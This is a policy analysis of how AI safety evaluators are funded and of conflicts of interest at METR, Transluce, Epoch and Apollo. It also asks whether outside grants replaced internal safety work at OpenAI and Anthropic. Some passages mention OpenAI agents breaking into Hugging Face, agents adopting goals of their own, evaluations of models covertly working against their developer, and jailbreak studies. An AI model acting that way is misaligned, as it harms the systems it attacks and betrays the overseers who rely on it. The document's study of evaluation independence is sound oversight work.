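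Much of the Health Effects Institute's design could work for AI, particularly the separate review committee and the duty to publish every result. A rule against sponsors' employees on the board would have to cover company directors too, since Zico Kolter advised the Alignment Project while he sat on OpenAI's board. Balanced funding would be harder to arrange because a public agency would have to match the companies' money for decades. Speed is also a problem, since the institute's reanalysis came out three years after the air quality rules it was meant to check, and a developer would replace its model many times in that period. Developers would need to keep old models available so that someone could repeat a disputed test.

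Researchers could also measure the funding effect in AI safety directly, by copying Barnes and Bero's design. They would collect papers that judge whether a model or safeguard is safe enough, have people who don't know who funded the papers classify the conclusions, and compare papers with and without developers' support. An effect as large as the one in tobacco would show up in a few dozen papers. Detecting an effect the size of Cochrane's, with favorable conclusions in 80 percent of funded papers and 60 percent of the others, would take about 80 papers in each group. The hardest part would be sorting the papers, because authors don't always disclose free credits or special access to a model, and counting those papers as independent would make the effect look smaller than it is.

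## Which AI safety nonprofits take developers' money, and on what conditions

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their employees. Transluce, another nonprofit that tests models, accepts gifts from those employees. The research group Epoch AI does paid work for the companies.

| | METR | Transluce | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from developers | Refuses it | Allows it within limits, but received none in 2025 | Takes paid contracts |
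| Gifts from developers' employees | Refuses them | 38% of revenue in 2025 | No rule on its funders page |
| Free tokens or credits | Uses "significant" amounts | Allows them, and discloses them in its research | No rule on its funders page |

An evaluator could go further and refuse free services and special access too, though none of these three does. It would then have to buy its own tokens and wait until a model's public release to test it. A group that campaigns or studies policy can refuse all support from developers much more easily, because it doesn't need to examine unreleased models.

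### METR

METR's funding comes mainly from donations. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI systems. Developers provide access and free tokens, which METR uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

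METR doesn't say on its funding page how much the tokens it gets from AI companies are worth. If a company withdrew tokens worth 2 percent of METR's budget, the loss would hardly hurt it, but at 30 percent METR would have to find a lot of money quickly. In either case, no donor could replace the access to the company's models.

METR turns down any donation made by a frontier company's employee or at an employee's direction. The latter presumably includes gifts through donor-advised funds. In an earlier fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR said it was open to gifts from individual staff at AI companies, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and that such gifts stayed below half of its funding. It gave this as an example of how it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

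METR doesn't explain the change on its funding page. It argues more generally that independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. Its work also gives it a more specific reason, because METR judges companies' arguments that their models are safe. An engineer who owns Anthropic shares could lose money if METR found Anthropic's argument weak. The old limits excluded company leaders but would have let METR depend on hundreds of such engineers for 49 percent of its budget, and a single harsh report could have upset all of them.

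The refusal makes hiring harder for METR, which competes with developers for people who understand how the newest models are trained and safeguarded. In the earlier post, METR wrote that fundraising limited its recruiting to some degree, especially as AI companies' pay was "skyrocketing". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Anthropic pays people in its Residency $350,000 to $500,000 a year. At that rate, $5 million would cover pay for 10 to 14 researchers, but not computing or offices.

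Employees' gifts could pay for many of those researchers. Anthropic matches some employees' pledges three to one, so METR could lose $4 million by turning down a $1 million gift. Refusing such gifts will probably mean giving up more money after spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees can first sell or give away most of their shares.

### Transluce and Epoch AI

Transluce accepts donations from AI developers' employees. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees supplied 32 percent of its 2025 revenue and OpenAI employees 6 percent, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce can also charge developers for evaluations if both sides disclose the payment, but it hadn't done so by early November 2026. It accepts no funding that would give the funder editorial control or put a subject off limits.

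Transluce also bars its own people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it. The same rule covers financial interests held by a spouse or dependent. Transluce itself holds no shares in developers.

Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there when they gave. An engineer who donated the day after leaving Anthropic would not be counted, even if all their wealth was still in Anthropic shares. The share of Transluce's revenue that depends on developers' success could therefore be higher than 38 percent.

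Epoch AI's *Funders* lists work for or with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including model evaluations and the FrontierMath problems, which caused trouble over undisclosed funding. Before Epoch takes a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence and whether the work will be public. It also tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that donors don't subsidize a rich company. It promises to disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. The list gives no contract sums, so readers can't tell what share of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI.

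Unlike Transluce, Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It reasons that the gains will give it more money in scenarios where its work matters most. That makes sense as a hedge, and much of Epoch's work is collecting data on trends rather than judging safety. But Epoch also evaluates models, and its shares give it a small financial stake in how those models do.

Epoch's budget depends much more on one philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, than on Epoch's shares. Epoch lists donations of $70,000 or more, and those with a published amount add up to about $50.1 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of that, or 96 percent. Counting smaller donations and income from contracts would lower the percentage somewhat, but losing Coefficient Giving would still leave a very large gap in Epoch's budget.

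### Apollo, Redwood and FAR.AI

It is less clear what Apollo Research, Redwood Research and FAR.AI accept. Apollo has taken a grant from the AI Safety Fund, to which four developers contributed. In November 2026 it also agreed to put six people inside OpenAI for four months, to assess whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the publication terms:

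- OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.
- Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.
- Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

Mowshowitz doesn't mention a fee, but OpenAI offers its outside testers payment or credits, so it may well have done so here. The terms protect Apollo's findings fairly well in this project, but they don't show how much Apollo needs the next one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources, and evaluators need funding to get more.

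Coefficient Giving funded Redwood's investigation of OpenAI's agents, but that doesn't show whether Redwood would take a developer's money for other work. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, has signed a public letter calling for independent evaluators, but he signed in a personal capacity, so the letter doesn't bind FAR.AI.

### Depending on developers at one remove

A nonprofit that takes no money from developers can still depend on their success, because many of its donors own shares in them. For instance, the money available to Coefficient Giving may depend on the Anthropic stake that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved into a nonprofit.

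The size of the stake is unconfirmed. Bass (2026), a critic who wants Congress to investigate Anthropic, claimed on X that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier.

Bass also claimed that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, which is wrong because METR takes no money from AI companies. METR doesn't list Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures among its supporters either, but its list is incomplete. The list does include pooled funds and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who invested in Anthropic in 2021. Epoch's connection to Anthropic is easier to trace, through Coefficient Giving and a $600,000 gift from Jaan Tallinn, who led that 2021 investment round.

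An example with invented numbers shows how much weaker this incentive is than a direct payment:

1. A philanthropy with all its wealth in one developer's shares gives an evaluator $5 million a year.
2. The evaluator publishes a damning report, and the share price falls by 5 percent.
3. The philanthropy cuts all its grants by 5 percent, so the evaluator loses $250,000 a year.

If the developer had paid the $5 million itself, it could have ended the contract, and the evaluator would have lost 20 times as much. A philanthropy that worries about AI might even increase the grant after a damning report. A crash in AI shares is a greater danger because it would shrink many safety groups' budgets at once, regardless of their conduct.

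Both the money from AI wealth and safety nonprofits' dependence on it are likely to grow. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he says is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies being scrutinized.

### A standard and a letter from the evaluators

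Twelve research organizations, including METR and Transluce, belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which has written a standard called AEF-1 for independent evaluations. An evaluator that follows it fills in a checklist for each report. Among the requirements:

- The developer must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and apply it.
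- The evaluator must disclose conflicts relevant to the evaluation, such as a competitor's shareholding in it.
- The checklist asks whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

In September 2026 the heads of several developers backed the idea of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. More than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton, then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, dated September 18. The signatories want evaluators to see what a company's senior risk staff can see, to speak directly to its board, and to publish their findings after a time-limited check for secrets.

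The letter is fairly permissive about money. A developer may pay its evaluator an ordinary fee, but may not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make a payment depend on the findings. The signatories also want funding arranged so that evaluators are confident of keeping it after an unflattering report, but they don't specify who should pay.

Anthropic made its own arrangement within a day or so. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and that it acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A firm as big as Accenture can afford to lose one client's evaluation fees, which a small nonprofit often can't. But if Accenture also does significant other business with Anthropic, the arrangement fails the letter's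 first condition.

OpenAI's choice of Goodfire, an interpretability company, raises a similar problem. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Anthropic also invested in Goodfire in 2025, so a competitor of OpenAI may own part of the company assessing it.

### The dispute over evaluators' independence

Joe Bak-Coleman, who also led the 2025 paper on industry influence in technology research, makes a structural case against the Forum's members in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. For example, Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and worked at the philanthropy Longview before leading Guidelight, a member of the Forum. The paper asks readers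 to imagine BP and Shell in place of the AI companies, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paying for the inspectors.

People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. That led to a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), on the gaps in the standard. The checklist's question about employment covers only people who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation, so it misses someone who left last month or has a job offer from the company. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found three cases:

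- One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during METR's November 2026 assessment of the company. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its published safety report on GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

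These gaps are real, but the evaluators had disclosed some of the facts. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure, and METR had announced Cunningham's previous job in its 2025 progress report. AEF-1 also imposes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which an honest evaluator could read as covering job offers. But relying on that duty is risky because evaluators may overlook a conflict or prefer not to mention it, which is what a checklist is meant to catch.

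Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, focuses on personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from Constellation's research center, which also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw, problems that would remain even if METR's funding created no conflict of interest.

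Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charities and that former employees have sold theirs, which would weaken the financial motive. Bak-Coleman answers that independence also depends on how an outsider sees it, and cites METR's own test for conflicts: whether a reasonable person who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". It's a good test, but the answer will depend on the outsider, who will trust METR less when comparing it with an ideal inspector and probably more when comparing it with a developer's own safety team.

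#### Ties and biased findings

None of these critics shows that a tie to a developer changed a result. The closest thing to evidence is METR's admission that its need for good relations with companies affected some decisions in a 2026 assessment. That pressure came from METR's need for access rather than from money, so its refusal of donations does not reduce it.

An evaluator might also be biased toward finding danger, to please donors who give because they fear AI. A brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, shows how hard such bias is to identify. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, published on September 21, 2026, examined the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It blamed neglected cybersecurity basics and warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

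Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. The brief hardly favored OpenAI, so it is poor evidence that investors' money softened the panel's judgment. A critic could still argue that the panel exaggerated the risk to suit the same donors. But if both a mild report and a harsh one count as proof of bias, the findings can't show whether the accusation is true.

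The UN's scientific panel on AI named its funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but did not disclose the amounts, as Tech Policy Press notes in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. The document that set up the panel also did not specify how the panel would decide its working rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The equivalent rules at the UN's climate panel cover conflicts of interest.

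Transluce's donation figures would allow a fairer test of bias. Anthropic's employees gave it more than five times as much as OpenAI's did. If those donations influenced its evaluations, Transluce should rate Claude more favorably, relative to OpenAI's models, than evaluators with other funders do on similar tests. Researchers could compare the rankings once enough reports exist.

### Comparing the remedies

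Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it made most of this dispute possible, since Bak-Coleman could trace many of the ties only because the organizations had published them. But disclosure doesn't remove the incentive, and a reader who learns that 32 percent of an evaluator's money came from Anthropic's staff has no way to adjust the evaluator's findings for it.

Capping the share of revenue from any one source goes further and can be very expensive. If Transluce limited all gifts from developers' employees to 25 percent of its revenue, it would have to give up about 17 percent of its 2025 income or find new donors. A 50 percent cap on any single donor would have cost Epoch more than $45 million from Coefficient Giving. Caps are better suited to a field with more funders than AI safety has.

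Recusal is easier than giving up funding, because it only removes a person from one project. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. Its co-authors include staff from METR, Transluce, Apollo and Epoch, so some evaluators recognized this gap months before Bak-Coleman wrote about it. American heart associations let experts with a relevant tie discuss a guideline but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects, a compromise that would suit a small field. Under a similar rule, a former OpenAI engineer could explain OpenAI's systems to METR's team without judging the results.

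Public funding removes direct financial dependence on developers, but it brings other conflicts of interest. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes how Britain awarded a £720,000 contract without competition to Mila, an institute Yoshua Bengio founded, to support a government-commissioned report, partly because Bengio chaired that report. Bengio also advises the Alignment Project and leads work that it funds. Kahl accepts that each role may have proper rules, but argues that nobody has shown who checks the roles in combination.

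A levy on developers would provide steadier money than philanthropy, which Koivula and Tlaie call unpredictable and insufficient. The levy would also prevent any one company from punishing an evaluator, which disclosure and recusal do not do. The industry as a whole could still have too much influence, particularly since Koivula and Tlaie want the companies' own Frontier Model Forum to start the fund.

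Brundage and colleagues propose adding a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the board that has overseen American company auditors since the Enron scandal. A government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation for poor work. It could also repeat a sample of evaluations and compare the results, which would catch a biased evaluator whether the bias came from donors, friendships or the hope of a job.

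## Whether outside funding replaces internal safety work

A developer that uses an outside evaluator might close one of its own safety teams because outsiders now do the checking. This could leave its models less safe, even if the evaluator has no conflicts of interest. Grants to professors could have the same effect. Finding out whether this happens would require knowing whether developers that spend more on outside research spend less on internal safety work than they otherwise would have, and whether the outside work achieves what the internal work would have.

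Because internal budgets are growing fast, a safety team can get more money every year and still get less than it would have without the outside program. A developer can also cut a team's computing power or authority without reducing its budget.

### A simple model

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on its own safety teams, which complete one useful study for each million. It then starts giving $10 million a year to outside researchers. They can't see its unreleased models, so they complete only 0.6 useful studies per million, or six in total.

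If outside work is a substitute, managers decide that outsiders now cover part of the job and cut the internal budget by $8 million. If it is a complement, the outsiders' findings help the internal teams. For example, a faster way to detect deception might make those teams 5 percent more productive. The company then adds $5 million to the internal budget because each dollar spent there achieves more.

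| | Inside spending | Outside spending | Inside studies | Outside studies | Total studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100M | $0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Substitutes | $92M | $10M | 92 | 6 | 98 |
| Complements | $105M | $10M | 110 | 6 | 116 |

In the substitutes case, the developer spends $2 million more than before but gets less safety research. If it had cut the internal budget by less than $6 million, the total amount of safety research would have gone up. Some substitution is therefore harmless, and it can be useful if outsiders do a job better or more cheaply than the company's staff.

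The two effects can occur together. If a tool makes a safety team 5 percent more productive, the company has a reason to spend more on the team, but it can also get the same work from fewer people.

### What research on other companies found

Economists have studied a similar choice in manufacturing, where companies can do their own research or get knowledge from elsewhere. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that a company needs its own experts to use what outsiders discover. Absorptive capacity is their term for the ability to recognize the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it, which a company builds largely by doing related research itself.

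They doubt that a company can buy this ability by hiring consultants or new staff when it needs them. Much of the necessary knowledge concerns the company's own products and routines, which people only learn by working there. One expert reading the outside research isn't enough either, because colleagues must know enough to understand that person's explanations.

A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may suffer what Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". It no longer understands which outside discoveries matter, so it sees no reason to invest again, and catching up gets more expensive each year. A developer that closed its interpretability team and paid professors to do the work could face lockout. The professors might find a reliable sign of deception in a model's internal activity, and nobody at the company would know how to look for it during training.

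Cohen and Levinthal theorized that companies need their own research to absorb outside knowledge. If so, companies should do more research when that knowledge is hard to apply. Basic science is usually harder to apply than applied science, because nobody produced it with a particular company's needs in mind. Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory with data on 1,719 business units of 318 American firms from 1975 to 1977. Research managers had rated, on a seven-point scale, how important various sciences and outside sources were to progress in their industry.

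The results mostly fit the prediction. In one version of the analysis, each extra point of importance for a basic science was associated with research spending about 0.19 percent of sales higher, while each extra point for an applied science was associated with spending 0.08 percent of sales lower. Knowledge from universities was also associated with more company research than knowledge from equipment suppliers was. However, the study didn't measure absorptive capacity directly, and it covers companies that wanted to profit from outside knowledge.

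In a 2004 working paper, *In Search of Complementarity in the Innovation Strategy*, Cassiman and Veugelers looked more directly at whether internal and outside research are complements. They give detailed results for 269 Belgian manufacturers that were trying to introduce new products or processes. They counted a firm as buying in knowledge if it licensed technology, contracted out research, took over another company for its technology or hired away skilled staff. They then compared the share of each firm's sales from products it had introduced or substantially improved in the previous two years.

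| Source of knowledge | Firms | Sales from new or improved products |
|---|---|---|
| Own research and bought-in knowledge | 178 | 20.5% |
| Own research only | 59 | 13.5% |
| Bought-in knowledge only | 16 | 9.7% |
| Neither | 16 | 14.9% |

Two activities are complements if adding one helps more when a firm already does the other. Among firms with their own research, those that also bought outside knowledge got 7 percentage points more of their sales from new products than those that didn't, while among firms without their own research, buyers got 5.2 points less, a gap of 12.2 points. The test for complementarity remained statistically significant after controlling for differences such as firm size and industry.

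However, well-run firms may be more likely both to combine the two activities and to have successful products. When Cassiman and Veugelers tried to correct for how firms choose their strategy, they could no longer confirm that the activities were complements. The correction was unreliable, because their models put only 56 to 61 percent of firms in the right category. Two of the four groups also had just 16 firms each. The published version, *In Search of Complementarity in Innovation Strategy* (Cassiman and Veugelers, 2006), concludes that the activities are complements, but that the strength of the effect depends on the firm's circumstances, an important one being how much the firm relied on universities and research centers for information.

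AI developers that fund professors also rely on universities, so this is mildly encouraging. But a developer that gives an unrestricted gift isn't buying technology, and neither study measured safety. Even if its staff fully understand a discovery, a company has less reason to use it if it would delay a release than if it would sell more products.

### Which work can go outside

Outside funding can replace internal work only on tasks that outsiders can do. Some safety tasks require only money from the developer, but others require control over its systems.

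| Task | Can outsiders do it? |
|---|---|
| Theory, such as when a weak system can reliably supervise a stronger one | Yes |
| Experiments on models that anyone can download | Yes, with enough computing power |
| Tests of a released model | Mostly, if the company's terms allow them |
| Tests of an unreleased model | Only with the company's permission and enough time |
| Changes to how the company trains its next model | No, though they can suggest methods |
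| Constant monitoring of the company's own AI agents | Mostly not, though they can inspect the system |
| The decision to delay or cancel a release | No, though they can publish a warning |

OpenAI described a similar division in February 2026, when it announced its grant to the Alignment Project. It wrote that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power, and it wanted much of this work to stay closely tied to how it builds and releases models. It said independent researchers could explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that might not fit any one organization's plans. OpenAI acknowledged that companies "do not retain a comparative advantage" in many kinds of useful research.

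It also gave a good reason to fund work unlike its own. If today's main methods stop working as AI advances, research that never depended on them becomes much more valuable.

Under this division, outside and internal research complement each other, but a company could also use it to justify replacing internal work with outside funding. A company that sees no advantage in doing theory itself has little reason to employ theorists. Cohen and Levinthal's results suggest that it should keep some anyway, because theory is the kind of outside knowledge that takes the most expertise to apply. If a mathematician funded by the Alignment Project proves something about supervising stronger systems, someone at OpenAI has to notice that the proof applies to its training method and then change the method.

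Cuts at the bottom of the table are more serious. If a developer dismisses the people who monitor its agents, a university grant will not replace them.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the case critics can most easily cite as an example of outside funding replacing internal safety work. OpenAI announced the team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023). The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to expand that system's work. It would check its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether its tests caught them.

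The plan needed far more computing power than a normal research project. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", which was ambiguous. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team might have expected 20 units every year or 20 units spread over four years. The amount promised also didn't grow with OpenAI's supply, so if that supply later rose to 400 units, 20 units would be only 5 percent of it.

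It was also unclear who would get the computing power. OpenAI dedicated it to solving the problem and called the new team its "chief basic research bet", but expected many other teams to contribute. OpenAI could therefore have counted those teams' work towards the 20 percent.

In December 2023, the same project launched the $10 million Fast Grants for outside researchers. By then the team was already struggling to get computing power, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20 percent. OpenAI reviewed the team's regular allocation every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but managers routinely turned down this team's requests.

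One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years with most of the computing power in the fourth. On the second reading, a small allocation in the first year wouldn't have broken the promise. But OpenAI closed the team after ten months, before it could receive the rest.

Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then had to reinstate him. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, which left the team without the only member who had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

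Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike made a similar complaint publicly after resigning in May 2024, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever had left days earlier. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

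Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work. Kahn describes their approach as a shift from theoretical ways to make future models safe to testing models under development. That strategy is defensible, but the 2023 pledge was about the safety of future models.

### Later changes to OpenAI's teams

OpenAI has reorganized its safety work several times since. The table sets these changes beside its outside funding.

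| Date | Inside OpenAI | Outside funding |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Superalignment team and computing pledge | Public-input and cybersecurity grants already announced |
| December 2023 | Team short of computing power, according to Kahn's sources | $10 million Fast Grants, with Eric Schmidt |
| May 2024 | Superalignment team closed | No sign of a second round of Fast Grants |
| September 2024 | Mission Alignment team created | – |
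| February 2026 | Closure of the Mission Alignment team reported | $7.5 million for the Alignment Project |
| July 2026 | Safety and research merged; Preparedness team reportedly closed, which OpenAI denies | Safety Fellowship due to start in September |

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team promoted the company's stated aim that artificial general intelligence should benefit everyone, both to its own staff and to the public. OpenAI disbanded the team, moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The news came in the same month as the Alignment Project grant, but the timing is probably a coincidence, because the grant is for mathematicians and economists, who don't do the work the team did.

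Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026 as the company put its safety and research teams under one person, Mia Glaese. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had made a similar change less than two years before. A merger might help safety researchers influence how the company trains its models, which fits OpenAI's argument that the two kinds of work belong together. It could also weaken the safety researchers' position if their manager has to choose between a safety test and a research deadline.

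The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, only weeks after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* without first asking OpenAI for comment, and later added the company's denial, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

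In both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject, and neither account suggests that OpenAI stopped doing the work. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together. For example, a model might be only moderately good at hacking and at biology, but dangerous to a laboratory whose computers it could break into. Whether separate experts would catch this depends on how closely they work together under Jain.

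### Why the sequence doesn't prove substitution

OpenAI launched grants for outside researchers, reportedly denied computing power to its own safety team, and then closed the team. The grants may have replaced internal safety work, but other explanations fit the details better.

The grants came from the Superalignment project itself, so the same people wanted both outside research and more internal computing power. Kahn reports no source blaming the grants. The sources described executives who prioritized other work and a team that had lost its most powerful supporter. One source said the shortage of computing power began when the team was formed, which would mean it started before the grants existed.

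OpenAI's internal and outside work on alignment seem to have declined together after the company closed the team working on it. The Fast Grants apparently had no second round, and the company's next large alignment grant came almost two years later. This also doesn't fit well with the idea that OpenAI was moving alignment research outside, since its outside funding should then have risen.

The grants couldn't have replaced what the team lost. If OpenAI's computing supply had been worth $1 billion, 20 percent of it would have been worth $200 million, or 20 times the value of the grants. OpenAI also later classed research that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing power as work for the company itself.

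Grants could also replace internal work indirectly, which is harder to rule out. Announcing a $10 million grant might improve a company's reputation enough to make a much larger internal cut less embarrassing. But when critics attacked OpenAI over the Superalignment and Preparedness teams, the replies in these reports cited the company's internal work, not its grants. Showing that the grants made a difference would require records of the decision, such as a message in which an executive refused a team's request because outsiders were already studying the problem.

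### Anthropic as the opposite case

In Anthropic's public record, outside funding looks much more like a complement to internal safety work than a replacement for it. When Anthropic launched its fellowship, it said that earlier work with outsiders had helped it "speed up progress towards our AI safety priorities". Leike, who had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, recommended the program in the announcement.

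The earlier projects covered several of the same problems as Anthropic's own research. One studied whether a debate between two AI models helps a less knowledgeable judge find the right answer. Another studied jailbreaks that fill a long prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers. Anthropic planned to assign its own researchers as mentors in these areas, so it evidently didn't intend to leave this work to outsiders.

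Anthropic's fellowship has also enlarged its own staff. If 150 fellows had finished when Anthropic reported hiring over 35 percent of them, it had hired more than 50, about twice as many people as OpenAI's Superalignment team had when it closed. One fellow's method for blocking new jailbreaks is now part of Anthropic's safeguards. Adopting it required internal staff who could recognize its value and build it into a product.

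Growth in both outside funding and internal safety work doesn't prove that one caused the other. Anthropic's revenue rose enormously over the same period, so it could afford more of both. It doesn't appear to publish how many safety researchers it employs, what share of its computing power they get, or how many have left. Its computing costs in the first nine months of 2026 were more than four times those in the same period of 2025. If its safety staff only doubled in that time, it would have less than half as many safety staff per dollar spent on computing.

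The program also takes mentors away from their own research. A fellow who takes up half a day of a mentor's week has to contribute at least a tenth of what the mentor would have done full-time to make up for the lost time. Most good fellows probably do, but a mentor with a weak group could easily lose more research than the fellows produce.

### What an outside check adds

Internal teams couldn't match the value of some outside work, whatever their budget, because people who share training, tools and a manager tend to miss the same things.

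Suppose a company's internal team misses 20 percent of serious faults. If the company adds a second internal team that uses similar methods and misses three quarters of the faults the first team missed, the two teams together still miss 15 percent. If it instead brings in outsiders who miss half of all faults, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first team's, only 10 percent get through. The outsiders are the better addition even though they are much worse at finding faults in general.

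Customers and regulators have more reason to believe an outside researcher's result than the company's own. An outsider with the right to publish can also make a warning public after managers have rejected it, while an employee who does the same may lose their job.

These benefits shrink if the outsiders depend on the company's money, use its methods or need its approval to publish. Outside testing also doesn't remove the need for internal staff, who have to give evaluators the right version of a model, understand their report and fix the problems they find. A developer that used a week of outside testing to justify shrinking its own testing team would lose the team's work and much of its ability to act on the outsiders' findings.

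### Data that would settle the question

For each quarter, developers would need to publish, or give to an auditor in confidence:

- The number of full-time safety staff on each topic, with a definition that stays the same from year to year.
- The computing power that safety teams requested, the amount they received, and the company's total.
- Payments to outside researchers on each topic, with credits at their real cost.
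- The outside findings that led to a change in training, safeguards or a release.

The computing figures alone would have settled most of the argument over the 20 percent pledge.

With five developers, ten topics and four years of figures, researchers would have 200 yearly observations. They could check whether a company that starts funding outside work on a topic later has fewer of its own staff on that topic, compared with its other topics. However, a company might fund outside work because it has already decided to leave a topic, and the grants would then seem to have caused a cut that was already planned. Pooled funds could help, since an administrator such as the UK AI Security Institute chooses the projects and may not know the company's staffing plans.

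An experiment would give a clearer answer. A developer could list 20 safety problems that outsiders can study, randomly pick ten for outside grants this year, and leave the other ten without grants until later. After two years, an auditor would compare how many hours the company's staff spent on each group. If they spent 1,000 hours on each problem without a grant and 700 on each problem with one, the grants replaced 30 percent of the internal work. Reviewers who didn't know which problems had grants could then judge whether the company understood the funded ones better or worse than the others. The auditor would also need to check how staff used the other 300 hours, because staff who moved to monitoring unreleased models would be doing work that outsiders can't.
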